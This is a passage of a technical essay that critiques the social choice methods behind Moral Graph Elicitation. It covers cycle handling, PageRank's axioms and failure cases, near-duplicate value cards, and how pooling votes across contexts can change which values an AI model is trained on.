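A wins even though 60 of the 100 people judge C wiser. Choosing B would override a majority of 65, and choosing C a majority of 75, so choosing A overrides the smallest majority. Other principles give different results; the Borda count, for instance, would choose B.

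Young's argument for Kemeny's rule assumes that cycles come from voters' mistakes, but mistakes are unlikely to explain this profile. If the correct ranking were A, B, C and each vote had an independent 60% chance of being right, about 40 of the 100 people would put C over A, and the chance of 60 or more doing so would be less than 1 in 10,000. If only 15 people had voted on that edge, the chance of nine or more putting C over A would be about one in ten. A cycle could therefore easily be an accident when there are few votes, but real disagreement or a shared bias is a more likely cause when there are many. In that case, choosing A is a compromise rather than a way of finding the correct answer.

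All of this also depends on how one measures the strength of an edge. Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, studied a numerical version of the problem. Their voters state how much of one harm is as bad as a unit of another, such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using a gallon of gasoline. Here are the answers of three voters, each of them consistent:

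| | Gallons of gasoline per unit of forest cleared | Bags of trash per gallon | Bags of trash per unit of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Second voter | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Third voter | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

The medians are inconsistent, since 200 gallons at two bags per gallon should make 400 bags. So asking people for amounts instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't solve the problem.

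Conitzer and colleagues choose the consistent set of numbers that is closest to the votes. When they measured closeness by simple differences, the outcome depended on the units. A gallon of gasoline came out as bad as 1.5 bags of trash, but when they measured forest in units 10,000 times smaller, it came out as bad as two bags, although the votes comparing gasoline with trash had not changed. Using logarithms removed this dependence.

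MGE would face a similar choice because its edges have different numbers of voters. Suppose 13 of 20 people put A over B, 15 of 20 put B over C, and 24 of 40 put C over A. The percentages are the same as before, so dropping the edge with the lowest percentage, C over A, makes A the winner. But A over B has the fewest supporters and the smallest lead (six votes, compared with eight for C over A), so dropping the weakest edge by either of those measures makes B the winner. Percentages seem fairer here because the software decides how many people see each story.

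Even percentages are unreliable when votes are scarce. If 15 random people vote on each edge, C over A will receive at least as high a percentage as A over B almost half the time, although its true support is five points lower. Ranking those two edges correctly 95% of the time would take about 500 votes on each, as many as there were participants in the entire trial.

Despite this, ranked pairs looks like the best default for a moral graph. It removes an edge only when stronger ones contradict it, and unlike Kemeny's rule, it doesn't have to rank values that participants left unranked. But the developers would need to keep the vote counts, since a graph that stores only accepted edges doesn't show which edge is weakest. If the two weakest edges in a cycle are too close to separate, treating the values in the cycle as tied would be more honest than choosing an edge to remove.

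Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two other ways to handle cycles. One is to split the model into personalised versions, which would give everyone in the profile their first choice. This abandons the original aim in the October report, which was to build one model that people across ideological groups could all consider wise, partly to avoid a proliferation of models with different tunings. Personalisation also works poorly when other people bear the consequences, as when a parent who gets the discipline model is choosing for a child as well.

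The other suggestion is to choose between the values by another method, such as voting. If each person votes for one favourite, A wins with 40 votes. A runoff between A and B gives the same result, because the 25 people who favour C prefer A to B. But in a series of head-to-head votes, the cycle means that the winner of the first contest would lose to the remaining value, so whoever set the order could choose the result. The suggestion therefore doesn't resolve the cycle until somebody specifies the voting rule, and the moral graph was supposed to replace voting for the most popular value.

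### Whether cycles reveal win-lose conflicts

Klingefjord and colleagues expect some questions to have no balancing value because they are fundamentally about who gains power and who loses it. They expect these questions to appear as cycles in the graph, so they suggest handling them with separate models or a vote.

A conflict over shares can produce a cycle, as in Sen's cake example, but cycles have other causes too. The preferences of the 100 people in the profile could form a cycle even if none of them had interests at stake. A cycle can also come from small samples or from a story that leaves out one of two goods.

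A conflict between two united groups never produces a cycle when everyone votes on every edge. If 55 people rank A over B over C and 45 rank them in reverse, the larger group wins every comparison. The graph looks coherent, with A at the top, even though 45% of the people disagree with every edge in it. In its August 2023 proposal, the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted the process to resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities", but a check for cycles would not detect this case.

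The lack of a balancing value doesn't imply a cycle either. Igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment stayed unranked, which doesn't amount to a power struggle.

The design may also hide the conflicts the institute hoped to detect. According to the August proposal, the interview filters out collective goals, the word "wise" discourages people from choosing in their own group's interest, and the question about comprehensive values assumes that a balance exists. If these filters work, participants will produce few cycles even when the question is a contest for power, because the filters change what people say about the question but not who benefits from the answer.

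Contested edges are a more direct sign of win-lose conflict than cycles are. In the example with 55 and 45 people, the same 45% oppose every edge, and the developers could see this in the vote records if they kept them. The institute's rule of discarding an edge when a substantial minority wants the opposite direction should remove these edges, provided both groups vote on them. The two edges that failed this test in the trial are therefore a better place to look for such conflict than its one small cycle, especially if the voters on each side belong to different parties.

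## How PageRank ranks the values

A context with no cycles still doesn't have a winner, because its arrows only compare values two at a time. Klingefjord and colleagues find the winner with PageRank, which gives each value v the score

S(v) = b + d × Σ S(u) / k(u)

The sum covers every value u with an edge to v, and k(u) is the number of edges leaving u. Each value passes on a fraction d of its score, called the damping factor, and receives a base score b. Only the relative scores matter, so we can set b to 1 and divide each score by the total at the end.

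*Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) describes the same calculation as a random walk. A walker starts at a random page and at each step either follows one of the current page's links, with probability d, or stops. The walker also stops if the page has no links. A page's score is proportional to the expected number of times the walker visits it. In a moral graph, the walker would be a person who starts with a random value and keeps moving to wiser ones.

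### Why votes travel along a chain

Klingefjord and colleagues compare PageRank to a chain of referrals. The Meaning Alignment Institute had given a fuller argument in August 2023, using three imaginary participants. Alice thinks Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect endorsed Betty's judgment on this subject, so it may be reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too.

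The institute proposed a setting, h, for how far up such a chain to go. A low h keeps the winner close to what people voted for directly, while a high h is meant to find values wiser than most people would have chosen themselves, at some risk to legitimacy. PageRank has no h, but its damping factor has a similar effect. With a damping factor of 0.85, if each value on a chain has only one outgoing edge, 85% of the first value's score reaches the second, 72% reaches the third and 61% reaches the fourth.

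The argument about Alice assumes that Betty herself compared her value with Carla's. In the trial, people who voted on the move from Betty's value to Carla's only had to hold a value similar to one of the two. Alice's vote for Betty's value therefore doesn't show that she trusts those voters, most of whom may have nothing to do with Betty. The referral analogy has the same weakness. A good candidate's recommendation deserves extra trust because good people often know who else is good, but the votes for Carla's value come from participants, not from Betty's value.

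A better reason to follow the chain is that "wiser" may be transitive. The discount at each step matters a great deal, though, and transitivity doesn't support it. A transitive relation holds as firmly over two steps as over one, whereas trust in other people's judgment might well fade with distance.

### Settings that change the result

The 2024 paper omits the damping factor, whether edges with more votes carry more weight, and what happens to the score of a value with no outgoing edges. The last omission matters because the wisest values are the most likely to have no outgoing edges. The Meaning Alignment Institute refers readers to its public repository for how it aggregates the graph.

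The defaults in NetworkX, a common Python package for analysing networks, are a reasonable guess at the settings the project used, but only the project's code can confirm them. By default, NetworkX uses a damping factor of 0.85, treats all edges equally unless the graph stores weights for them, and spreads the score of nodes with no outgoing edges evenly over the whole graph.

Spreading an end node's score evenly across all values gives each the same bonus. This amounts to raising the base score, so the ranking is the same as if the walker had stopped at the end node. Treating end nodes another way can change the winner, as can changing the damping factor.

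### When a value beats its own upgrade

Suppose participants agree that B is wiser than each of ten other values and that C is wiser than B. Each of the ten then has one outgoing edge, to B, and B has one outgoing edge, to C. C should win, since it is the only value that nothing beats.

With a damping factor of 0.85, each of the ten values scores 1. B scores 1 + 0.85 × 10 = 9.5, and C scores 1 + 0.85 × 9.5 = 9.075. B's share of the total is 0.332 and C's is 0.318, so a developer would train the model on B. The table compares this result with the results after three small changes to the graph.

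| Graph | Share of B | Share of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.332 | 0.318 | B |
| C also has a link to itself | 0.119 | 0.756 | C |
| All ten values also point to C | 0.210 | 0.389 | C |
| One of the ten also points to C | 0.322 | 0.324 | C |

C receives 1 plus 85% of B's score, so it ranks above B only if B scores less than 6.67. C still ranks higher when six values point to B, but a seventh puts B ahead. The more values people judge B to be wiser than, the more likely B is to outrank the value they judge wiser than B, which is the opposite of what the chain of referrals was meant to achieve.

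A higher damping factor would help in this case. C wins if the factor is above 0.9, so two developers who chose 0.85 and 0.95 would train on different values from the same judgments. But a higher factor doesn't help in the earlier example, where three values point to a, and a points to both b and c. Since a divides its score between two upgrades, it stays ahead of both at any damping factor.

The failure comes from missing judgments. If participants think B is wiser than the ten values and C is wiser than B, they would presumably also judge C wiser than the ten, but the software didn't collect those judgments. On a transitively closed graph, where every chain a → b → c comes with a direct edge a → c, PageRank ranks b above a for every edge a → b, as long as there are no cycles or edge weights. As with unanimous judgments, b receives everything that a receives plus part of a's own score, so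 S(b) ≥ S(a) + d × S(a)/k(a) > S(a).

Weighting the edges by votes would remove this guarantee. Suppose ten values each point to a with 15 votes and to b, c and e with 8 votes each, while a points to b, c and e with equal weights. The graph is transitively closed, and b, c and e are all wiser than a. Yet a scores 4.27 and the other three score 3.95 each, because the ten values divide their scores in proportion to votes and a receives the largest share. A developer could easily introduce this problem, since weighting seems like an obvious way to use more of the data.

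One remedy is to add the missing edges automatically before calculating the scores. This is consistent with Klingefjord and colleagues' assumption that judgments carry over along a chain. But a majority can accept each step of a chain and reject the move from its first value to its last, and the software would then add an edge that people had voted down. Adding the edges would also make PageRank largely unnecessary. In a transitively closed graph, ranking values by their number of incoming edges also respects every edge, because if an edge runs from B to C, then C has all of B's incoming edges plus the one from B.

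Another remedy is to count where the random walk ends instead of how often it visits each value. If twelve walkers start, one at each value in the example, an average of 9.1 finish at C and only 1.4 at B, although B gets more visits because nearly all of them pass through it. Counting endpoints seems closer to the purpose of a moral graph, which is to find where moral learning leads. It produces exactly the same ranking as adding a link from every end node to itself, so the change in the second row of the table is less arbitrary than it looks. A beaten value can still come first with this method, but only if its score is divided among six or more upgrades.

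If all edges count equally, ordinary PageRank gives B the same advantage over C whether five people judged C wiser or five thousand did. In that case, B's victory can't be defended as caution about thin evidence, even though ten edges support B and the only edge supporting C might rest on five votes. A developer worried about thin evidence should ask for more votes on the edge from B to C.

### What the axioms imply

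Computer scientists have studied PageRank in much the same way as social choice theorists study voting rules, by looking for conditions that only one rule can satisfy. Was and Skibski argue that a method's popularity, its intuitive interpretation or its success in other settings isn't a well-founded reason to use it on a new kind of network. They list six conditions and prove that PageRank is the only measure that meets them all:

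- Node Deletion: removing an option with no edges doesn't change the other scores.
- Edge Deletion: removing an edge doesn't change the score of any option that can't be reached from where the edge starts.
- Edge Multiplication: copying all of an option's outgoing edges the same number of times changes nothing.
- Edge Swap: if two options have equal scores and equally many outgoing edges, they can exchange the targets of their edges without changing any score.
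- Node Redirect: if two options have identical outgoing edges, merging them adds their scores together and leaves the others unchanged.
- Baseline: an option with no edges scores its base score.

Edge Deletion explains why B can beat C. In a graph with no cycles, no path from B leads back to it, so removing the edge from B to C doesn't change B's score. B scores 9.5 whether or not people have found a wiser value. This is reasonable on the web, where a page doesn't become less important by linking to another. In a moral graph, an outgoing edge means that people judged another value wiser, so it ought to count against the value it leaves.

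Was and Skibski use tennis to illustrate an equally odd consequence of Edge Multiplication. Several researchers have ranked players by PageRank, drawing an edge from the loser of each match to the winner. If we multiplied all the top player's losses by 1,000, that player would still rank first, despite now having the most losses. The condition is useful on the web, where links are easy to create, because it stops people from gaining influence by adding thousands of copies. Wisdom judgments are harder to collect, and the software limits each person to three. Even if the project weights edges by votes, B's single outgoing edge has the same effect with 8 votes as with 800.

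To show that Edge Deletion doesn't follow from the other five conditions, Was and Skibski construct a measure that meets only those five. For any option without outgoing edges, it doubles the PageRank score and subtracts the base score. The measure is only a step in their proof, but it gives C 17.15 and B 9.5. So a rule can satisfy five of the six conditions and still choose the agreed upgrade here, though not in every graph. If B had two upgrades instead of one, each would score 9.075 and B would win again.

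Alon Altman and Moshe Tennenholtz's *Ranking Systems: The PageRank Axioms* (2005) gives an earlier set of axioms for a simpler version of PageRank with no damping, and these concern only the order of the options. Renaming the options mustn't change their order, and a link from an option to itself may raise that option but mustn't reorder the rest. The other three axioms require the order to stay the same after sending an option's links through a committee of intermediaries, merging two options that have the same outgoing links, or replacing an intermediary with direct links from its equally ranked supporters to its targets.

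We can learn little about moral graphs from these axioms. As Was and Skibski point out, the simpler version works only on strongly connected graphs, where one can get from any option to any other by following edges. Every option in such a graph lies on a cycle. A moral graph is supposed to have almost no cycles, so it should be far from strongly connected.

Altman and Tennenholtz also proved an impossibility theorem in *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* (2008). In their setting the voters are also the options, as when web pages link to one another. They call their first condition transitivity, though it isn't the transitivity of "wiser". Suppose each supporter of option A can be matched with a different supporter of option B that ranks at least as high. Then B should rank at least as high as A, and higher if one of B's supporters outranks its match or B has a supporter left over.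 The second condition, a form of independence, is that the order of two options should depend only on how their supporters rank relative to one another. No rule can satisfy both conditions on every graph.

In a graph without cycles, however, one rule can satisfy both. A value's supporters are the values that point to it, and values with no supporters tie for last. Of any other two values, the one whose best supporter ranks higher is ranked higher. If their best supporters tie, the next best are compared, and so on. If one value runs out of supporters first, the other ranks higher. This rule also respects every edge. If B points to C, then C ranks above B, because C's best supporter ranks at least as high as B, while B's own supporters all rank below B.

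But this rule mostly ranks values by the length of the longest chain leading to them. A value with one supporter at the end of a chain of five edges beats a value with fifty supporters at the end of a shorter chain. With around 15 votes per edge at best, one mistaken edge could easily put the wrong value first. PageRank gives more weight to the number of supporters, so it is less vulnerable to a single error, but it can choose B over C.

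Felix Brandt and Felix Fischer connected this work to voting theory in *PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution* (2007). A tournament solution chooses winners from a record of which options beat which, and a weak tournament allows some pairs to have no result, as in a moral graph. They found that the PageRank winners always belong to the Schwartz set if the damping factor approaches 1 and end nodes keep their own score. In a graph without cycles, this set contains only the unbeaten values, so B could not win under those conditions. The guarantee doesn't hold at a damping factor of 0.85 with even spreading. Brandt and Fischer also found that PageRank lacks several standard properties of tournament solutions, though it can narrow the choice much further than the usual methods.

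A developer can get most of the benefit of this guarantee without worrying about the damping factor by using PageRank to choose only among the unbeaten values in a context. That would select C, but two problems that arise between unbeaten values would remain.

### Votes on other values

Seven values in one context are enough to show how PageRank violates Arrow's independence condition. Participants judge X wiser than P and Q, and they judge Y wiser than R. The other two values, S and T, have no edges at first. We can then add new edges without touching any that lead to or from X or Y:

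| Graph | Score of X | Score of Y | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.70 | 1.85 | X |
| New edges from S and T to R | 2.70 | 3.30 | Y |
| New edges from P and Q to S and T | 1.57 | 1.85 | Y |

The first reversal is what Klingefjord and colleagues want from PageRank. People had already judged Y wiser than R, and they have now judged R wiser than S and T, so Y has more indirect support.

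The second reversal has no such justification. X loses only because P and Q now divide their scores among three upgrades instead of passing everything to X. If P is a slogan that almost any considered value improves on, then the more stories the software writes about P, the less each upgrade from P adds to another value's score.

The second reversal also makes agenda setting hard to notice. Somebody who wanted Y to win could leave every question about X or Y unchanged and generate more stories about moving from P and Q to other sensible values. Participants' honest answers would then make Y win. Nobody has suggested that this happened in the trial, but an audit that looked only at the votes for the leading values would miss this kind of manipulation.

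On the web, dividing a page's score equally among its links stops the page from gaining influence by linking to everything. Values in a moral graph don't choose their own edges, so the division isn't needed for that purpose. If each value instead passed its full 85% to every upgrade, X would keep its score of 2.70 and the second reversal would disappear. However, scores could then grow very quickly wherever many chains meet, and they might not settle if a cycle remained in the graph.

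### Near-identical cards

Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. Two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and both lose to a candidate most voters like less. Tideman devised the ranked pairs voting rule partly to avoid this problem, which also affects reward models trained on human comparisons.

A moral graph contains clones when two people describe the same value and the software stores each description as a separate card. Suppose four values point to X and three other values point to Y, with no other edges. X scores 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.4 and Y scores 3.55, so X wins. If the software instead stores X as two cards, X₁ and X₂, and two of the four values point to each, both cards score 2.7 and Y wins.

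Asking everybody about both versions wouldn't help. If all four values pointed to both X₁ and X₂, each value would split its score between the two cards, which would again score 2.7 each. X would still lose, even if the participants agreed on everything, because the software recorded it as two cards.

Clones of less wise values have the opposite effect. If the software stores one of the three values below Y as three separate cards, each pointing to Y, then Y has five incoming edges and scores 5.25, which puts it ahead of X, still a single card. A value can therefore rise in the ranking because several cards below it express the same idea in slightly different words. A group that favoured Y could in principle help it by submitting many versions of a value that Y was sure to beat, though each version would still need enough votes for its edge to Y to be included.

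Deduplication is supposed to prevent all this by keeping each value on a single card. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the software looks for duplicates by comparing only the cards' lists of what people pay attention to, ignoring titles. Two cards can merge only if they direct attention to exactly the same things and have roughly the same level of detail. A person who articulated one must feel that the other fully captures what they care about, and both people would have to consider any difference between the lists an oversight.

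These strict criteria tend to leave clones in the graph. One parent might describe looking for moments when a child's eyes light up, while another describes noticing which school subjects a child asks questions about. The second card is more specific, so the software should keep them separate, although most people would probably see both as the same value. Transition stories use only the cards that remain after this step, so a missed duplicate affects every later vote.

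Looser criteria can also cause problems, by adding cycles to the graph that no participant created. Suppose people judge curiosity wiser than strictness, and keeping one's word wiser than curiosity. If the software merged strictness and keeping one's word into a single card called discipline, curiosity would be both above and below discipline in the graph.

95% of participants felt well represented by their deduplicated card, which is evidence against too much merging. Klingefjord and colleagues think they could raise this figure to 99%. But the figure doesn't measure too little merging, since a person whose card stayed separate has no reason to complain that someone else's card says the same thing. Stricter matching would probably raise both the approval rate and the number of clones.

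Was and Skibski's Node Redirect condition offers a partial fix. If two cards have identical outgoing edges, merging them gives a card whose score is the sum of theirs. X₁ and X₂ both have no outgoing edges, so a developer who recognised them as clones could add their scores and get 5.4, enough to beat Y. The sum is higher than X's original 4.4 because each clone has its own base score. Developers could correct for this by dividing one base score between the clones, but they would still need to identify the clones first.

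The best check would be to build the graph several times, with stricter and looser rules for merging similar cards, and see whether the same values win. If a value's win depends on whether the software merges two cards, the result reflects the merging rule more than what people consider wise. With 85 cards, this would take little computing time, although participants might need to vote again on some of the merged cards.

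### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that PageRank is better than direct voting, despite its complications, because it brings the knowledge of experienced people to the top without anyone having to decide in advance who the experts are. The Meaning Alignment Institute had hoped for this from the beginning. In August 2023 it gave the example of a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, who might express a value that few others had thought of but that they would recognise as wiser once they read it.

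The trial tested this idea with the abortion scenario, using relevant life experience as a stand-in for expertise. A language model found 60 interviews in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These interviews produced 20 distinct values. The most common was Informed Autonomy, which came up in about 13 of the interviews (22%).

Klingefjord and colleagues then tracked the position of Informed Autonomy as they added edges from more participants. It rose towards the top when they ranked values by PageRank, but slipped slightly when they ranked them by the number of direct votes. They describe this as some evidence that expertise surfaces as more people take part, and plan to test it further with larger graphs. They make a stronger claim in the abstract, that the process "often" results in expert values rising to the top.

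One value in one scenario isn't enough to support the word "often", because any particular value would have about an even chance of rising even if PageRank moved values up or down at random. The other 19 values from the same 60 conversations would make a better test, because they also came from people with relevant experience. The claim would be much stronger if most of them rose under PageRank, and rose more than values from people without that experience. If most of them fell, Informed Autonomy's rise would look like chance.

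It isn't clear that Informed Autonomy is especially common among experienced people either. More than three quarters of the 60 conversations produced a different value. To call it an expert value, we would need to know how often it came up among everyone else who chose the abortion scenario. It could be just as common among them, since helping someone make their own informed decision is a fairly natural answer to the question.

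The example of Religious Adherence shows how much the choice of value matters. The participant behind it told a story about fearing they were pregnant at college, so they would arguably count as an expert by the same measure, yet their value ranked below Faith-anchored personal growth.

Informed Autonomy's rise could have several causes. With few participants the graph has few edges, so positions change a lot when a new edge is added, and one edge from a high-scoring value can lift another near the top. The lifted value might be wise, or it might rank high only because it ends a chain of values that many edges lead into. The order in which people took part also affects how positions change as the graph grows. Researchers could shuffle that order a thousand times, recalculate the positions each time, and see how often Informed Autonomy rises steadily and how often it jumps because of a single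 edge.

Even a convincing version of the result wouldn't show whether PageRank itself adds anything. The algorithm has no information about who has relevant experience, and it counts an experienced person's vote the same as anyone else's. That person's value can rise only if other participants read a story about it and agree that the move is a gain. Such a rise would be due largely to the cards and stories, and counting walkers' final stops or using ranked pairs might bring the same values to the top. Klingefjord has spoken of using "algorithms like PageRank", which leaves room for a replacement. Researchers could test PageRank's contribution by applying several rules to the same votes and comparing where each one puts all 20 values from the experienced group.

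## What happens when judgments depend on context

Every edge in a moral graph belongs to a context, so MGE makes a separate social choice for each context. Klingefjord and colleagues want this because people who enter a new role tend to develop values specific to it, such as a doctor's bedside manner. Edelman and colleagues similarly object to models in which each person has a single ordering of all outcomes, whatever the context.

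Suppose one parent, thinking about homework, says curiosity is wiser than discipline, and another, thinking about a child who keeps running into the road, says the opposite. In a graph without contexts, their votes count against each other, and if majorities accept both moves, the two values form a cycle. In a moral graph, the edge from discipline to curiosity can have the context "When motivation is an issue" and the reverse edge "When a child is in danger", and both parents may well accept both edges.

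Asking each parent about both situations would show whether they really disagree. If they still give different answers about the homework, dividing the graph by context will not settle the disagreement.

Describing the context more narrowly doesn't always help either. The participant behind the card Religious Adherence wanted it to apply only to fellow Christians, and the context "When the user is a Christian" might allow that. But the dispute over whether ChatGPT should help Muslims keep to their faith would remain under the context "When the user is a Muslim". Contexts like these also describe the user more than the situation, and with enough of them, a single model would behave much like a set of personalised models.

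### Pooling votes on one edge

Suppose ten people judge the move from discipline to curiosity in a context about homework, and nine accept it. Another ten judge the same move in a context about a child who has broken a promise, and only four accept it. If the software keeps the contexts separate, the edge passes for homework and fails for broken promises. If it treats them as one, the edge passes by 13 to 7. The model would then apply curiosity to questions about broken promises, even though six of the ten people who considered that case didn't think it was wiser than discipline.

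The pooled result also depends on how many people vote in each context. If 50 people had judged the broken promise and 40% of them had accepted the move, the pooled vote would be 29 for and 31 against. The edge would then fail for homework too, where nine of the ten people accepted it.

Pooling is safer when the contexts agree, since a majority in each is also a majority overall. But it can still change which of two edges has more support:

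| | Homework | Broken promise | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge E | 9 of 10 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| Edge F | 24 of 30 (80%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

Edge E has more support than F in both contexts, but F has more when the votes are pooled, because most of the votes on F came from the homework context, where both edges had high support. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It matters for rules such as ranked pairs, which break a cycle at its weakest edge. If E and F were the two weakest edges in a cycle, the rule would drop F when applied to each context separately, but would drop E when applied to the pooled votes.

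### When a value wins twice and then loses

Pooling can also change the winner of a PageRank ranking, even when the same value wins in both contexts. Suppose there are nine values and the damping factor is 0.85. In context 1, P, Q and R point to X, while T and U point to Z. In context 2, P, Q and R again point to X, while Z and S point to Y. With a base score of 1, the leading values score as follows:

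| Value | Context 1 | Context 2 | Merged graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Y | 1.00 | 2.70 | 4.15 |
| Z | 2.70 | 1.00 | 2.70 |

X wins in both contexts, but Y wins in the merged graph. Z's support comes from context 1 and the edge from Z to Y comes from context 2, so merging the two graphs passes Z's support on to Y. X gains nothing from having the same three edges in both contexts, because P, Q and R have no other edges and already passed X as much support as they could. Using PageRank only to choose among unbeaten values wouldn't help, since X and Y are both unbeaten.

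This breaks an axiom called consistency, or reinforcement, which Peyton Young used in 1975. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the axiom applies when two separate groups of voters choose from the same candidates. If any candidate wins in both groups, the winners of the combined vote must be exactly the candidates who won in both. The entry calls a violation the multiple districts paradox and describes it as an example of the more general phenomenon behind Simpson's paradox.

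Young proved that among rules that take rankings, treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and meet a technical condition called continuity, only scoring rules satisfy the axiom. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot and adds them up, as the Borda count does. Roger Myerson extended the result in 1995 to ballots that assign numbers to the candidates directly. Adding points satisfies the axiom because a candidate with the highest total in each group also has the highest total overall. If we counted incoming edges in the example, X would have six across the two contexts, and Y and Z would have two each. PageRank scores don't add up in this way, because a value's score depends on the scores of the values below it.

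Ranked pairs doesn't satisfy the axiom either. To see why, we can adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with nine people and three values:

| People | Context | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | 1 | B | C | A |
| 2 | 1 | C | A | B |
| 1 | 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | 2 | B | A | C |

In context 1 the three values form a balanced cycle, so a rule that treats them alike must produce a tie. B wins in context 2, so the axiom requires B to win overall. But when the votes are combined, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4. Ranked pairs must therefore choose A, as must any rule that always picks a value that beats every other by majority. A developer who wants to satisfy the axiom would have to use a rule closer to counting votes, and would lose the support that PageRank passes along chains.

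### Who decides where a context ends

In an election with several districts, everyone usually knows the boundaries before voting begins. In MGE, a language model writes the context labels, and participants don't vote on whether two labels mean the same thing. The model might write "When motivation is an issue" for some stories and "When a child has lost interest" for others. If these are the two contexts in the PageRank example, a developer who keeps them separate trains on X, and one who merges them trains on Y, even though no participant has changed an answer. A rule that satisfied Young's axiom would choose X either way.

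The better choice depends on whether the labels describe the same situation. If they do, it is reasonable for Y to win, because people judged Z wiser than T and U, and Y wiser than Z. If they don't, people judged Z wiser than T and U in one situation and Y wiser than Z in another, which gives no reason to think Y is wiser than T or U in either.

Matching labels also matters when a model uses the graph. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a context label for the current state of a conversation, and the system matched it to the labels on the edges. They say language models already extract contexts well, but they give no figures. Choosing the boundaries between contexts is another form of agenda setting. Developers could check how much this choice affects the results by having several models write and group the labels, then seeing which winners stay the same.

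It isn't clear how strictly the trial separated its contexts. Klingefjord and colleagues say they used PageRank to find winning values for each context, and both votes in their explanation of how votes build on each other come from the same context. But their graph of the rise of Informed Autonomy gives the value a single position at each stage and doesn't name a context. They write that in their experiments the context "is simply the prompt", which would mean three contexts, one for each scenario. Yet an appendix shows winning values for two contexts in each scenario, so there must have been at least six. This matters because ranking the pooled graph could produce different winners from ranking each context separately.

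### When contexts have too few votes

Narrow contexts avoid the problems with pooling, but they spread the same votes over more questions. Dividing the trial's 1,500 possible answers and 100 edges among six contexts would leave each with an average of at most 250 answers and about 17 edges. With twenty contexts, the averages would fall to 75 answers and five edges. PageRank would then have few chains to follow, so the ranking would mostly reflect which stories the software happened to write.

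Small numbers of voters can also make judgments appear to depend on context when they don't. Suppose 60% of people accept a move in each of the three contexts where it comes up. If a separate random group of five people votes in each context, the majority verdicts will differ between contexts about 65% of the time. A developer could conclude that the value suits only some situations, when the verdicts differ only because different people voted.

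Even the split between 9 to 1 and 4 to 6 is weaker evidence of a context effect than it looks. If people judged the move the same way in both contexts and 13 of the 20 votes were in favour, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time by chance. That might be convincing for one edge chosen in advance, but among 100 edges we should expect several such gaps.

A developer doesn't have to choose between merging two contexts completely and keeping them completely separate. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method for small groups, estimates support for an edge in one context as

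(y + m × p) / (n + m)

where y is the number of people who accepted the move in that context, n is the number who voted there, and p is the share who accepted it across all contexts. The weight m says how many votes the pooled result should count for. In the broken promise context, y is 4, n is 10 and p is 0.65. If m is 5, estimated support is 48% and the edge fails. If m is 10, it is 52.5% and the edge passes.

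The developers shouldn't set m by taste, since it can decide the result. They could estimate it from the moves that participants judged in several contexts, making m small if support varies a lot between contexts and large if it hardly varies. This would also give them a reason for the number of contexts they use, which otherwise depends on how a language model phrases its labels.

### Conversations with several contexts

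A conversation can pass through several contexts, each with its own winning value. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, a parent says their child doesn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin, then mentions that the boy is bored at school, and later describes feeling overwhelmed as a parent. GPT-4 retrieved values cards for each stage and used them to write its replies. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that different branches of the graph therefore support each other instead of competing. They also think a model is less likely to push any one value too far if that value applies only to part of a conversation.

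This is plausible when the values concern separate things, but participants never judge the combination. Suppose three contexts come up in a conversation with a parent. In each, the choice is between a value that leads the model to challenge the parent and one that leads it to comfort them. Three participants all think a good adviser would challenge the parent exactly once, but they disagree about when:

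| | Motivation is an issue | The parent is overwhelmed | The child has broken a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | Challenge | Comfort | Comfort |
| Second participant | Comfort | Challenge | Comfort |
| Third participant | Comfort | Comfort | Challenge |
| Majority | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort |

The majority prefers comfort in every context, so the model never challenges the parent, and all three participants think the result is bad advice.

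Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, described this problem for referendums. When people vote yes or no on three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for. In a version of the paper about elections to several offices, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker give an example with the same pattern as the table, and another with 13 voters in which each contest ends 7 to 6 and the winning combination is the only one that nobody chose. Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, showed that every combination sufficiently close to the winning one can also receive no votes, so the outcome may not be close to what anyone wanted.

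Brams and colleagues examined how about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County chose on 28 propositions in California's November 1990 ballot, and found that nobody had voted for the winning combination. They point out that this is not very surprising, since there were more than 268 million possible combinations. Their result for three environmental bond issues on the same ballot is more informative. The winning combination approved two bonds and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of voters supported it, and it ranked fifth out of eight. Approving all three had 26% support and rejecting all three had 25%.

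Brams and colleagues also show that Condorcet's cycle is a special case of this paradox. If voters are asked whether A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, a cycle means that a majority says yes to each question, even though no voter with a consistent ranking would say yes to all three. Separate contexts can therefore prevent some cycles between values but still produce a similar conflict between the winners of different contexts.

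This conflict isn't always harmful. Brams and colleagues note that even when nobody put a combination first, there may be no other combination that most people prefer to it. If participants judge each context on its own, the combined result may be a reasonable compromise. The problem arises when the best value in one context depends on what the model does in the others, as it did for the participants who wanted exactly one challenge. MGE cannot record this dependence because each judgment concerns only one context.

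Brams and colleagues discuss, as one remedy, letting people vote on whole combinations, either by approving as many as they like or by ranking them. They warn that this could become burdensome with more than about eight combinations. Three contexts with three candidate values each give 27 combinations, and ten such contexts give 59,049. For a moral graph, it would be more practical to generate complete conversations from the winning values and ask participants whether the replies make sense together.

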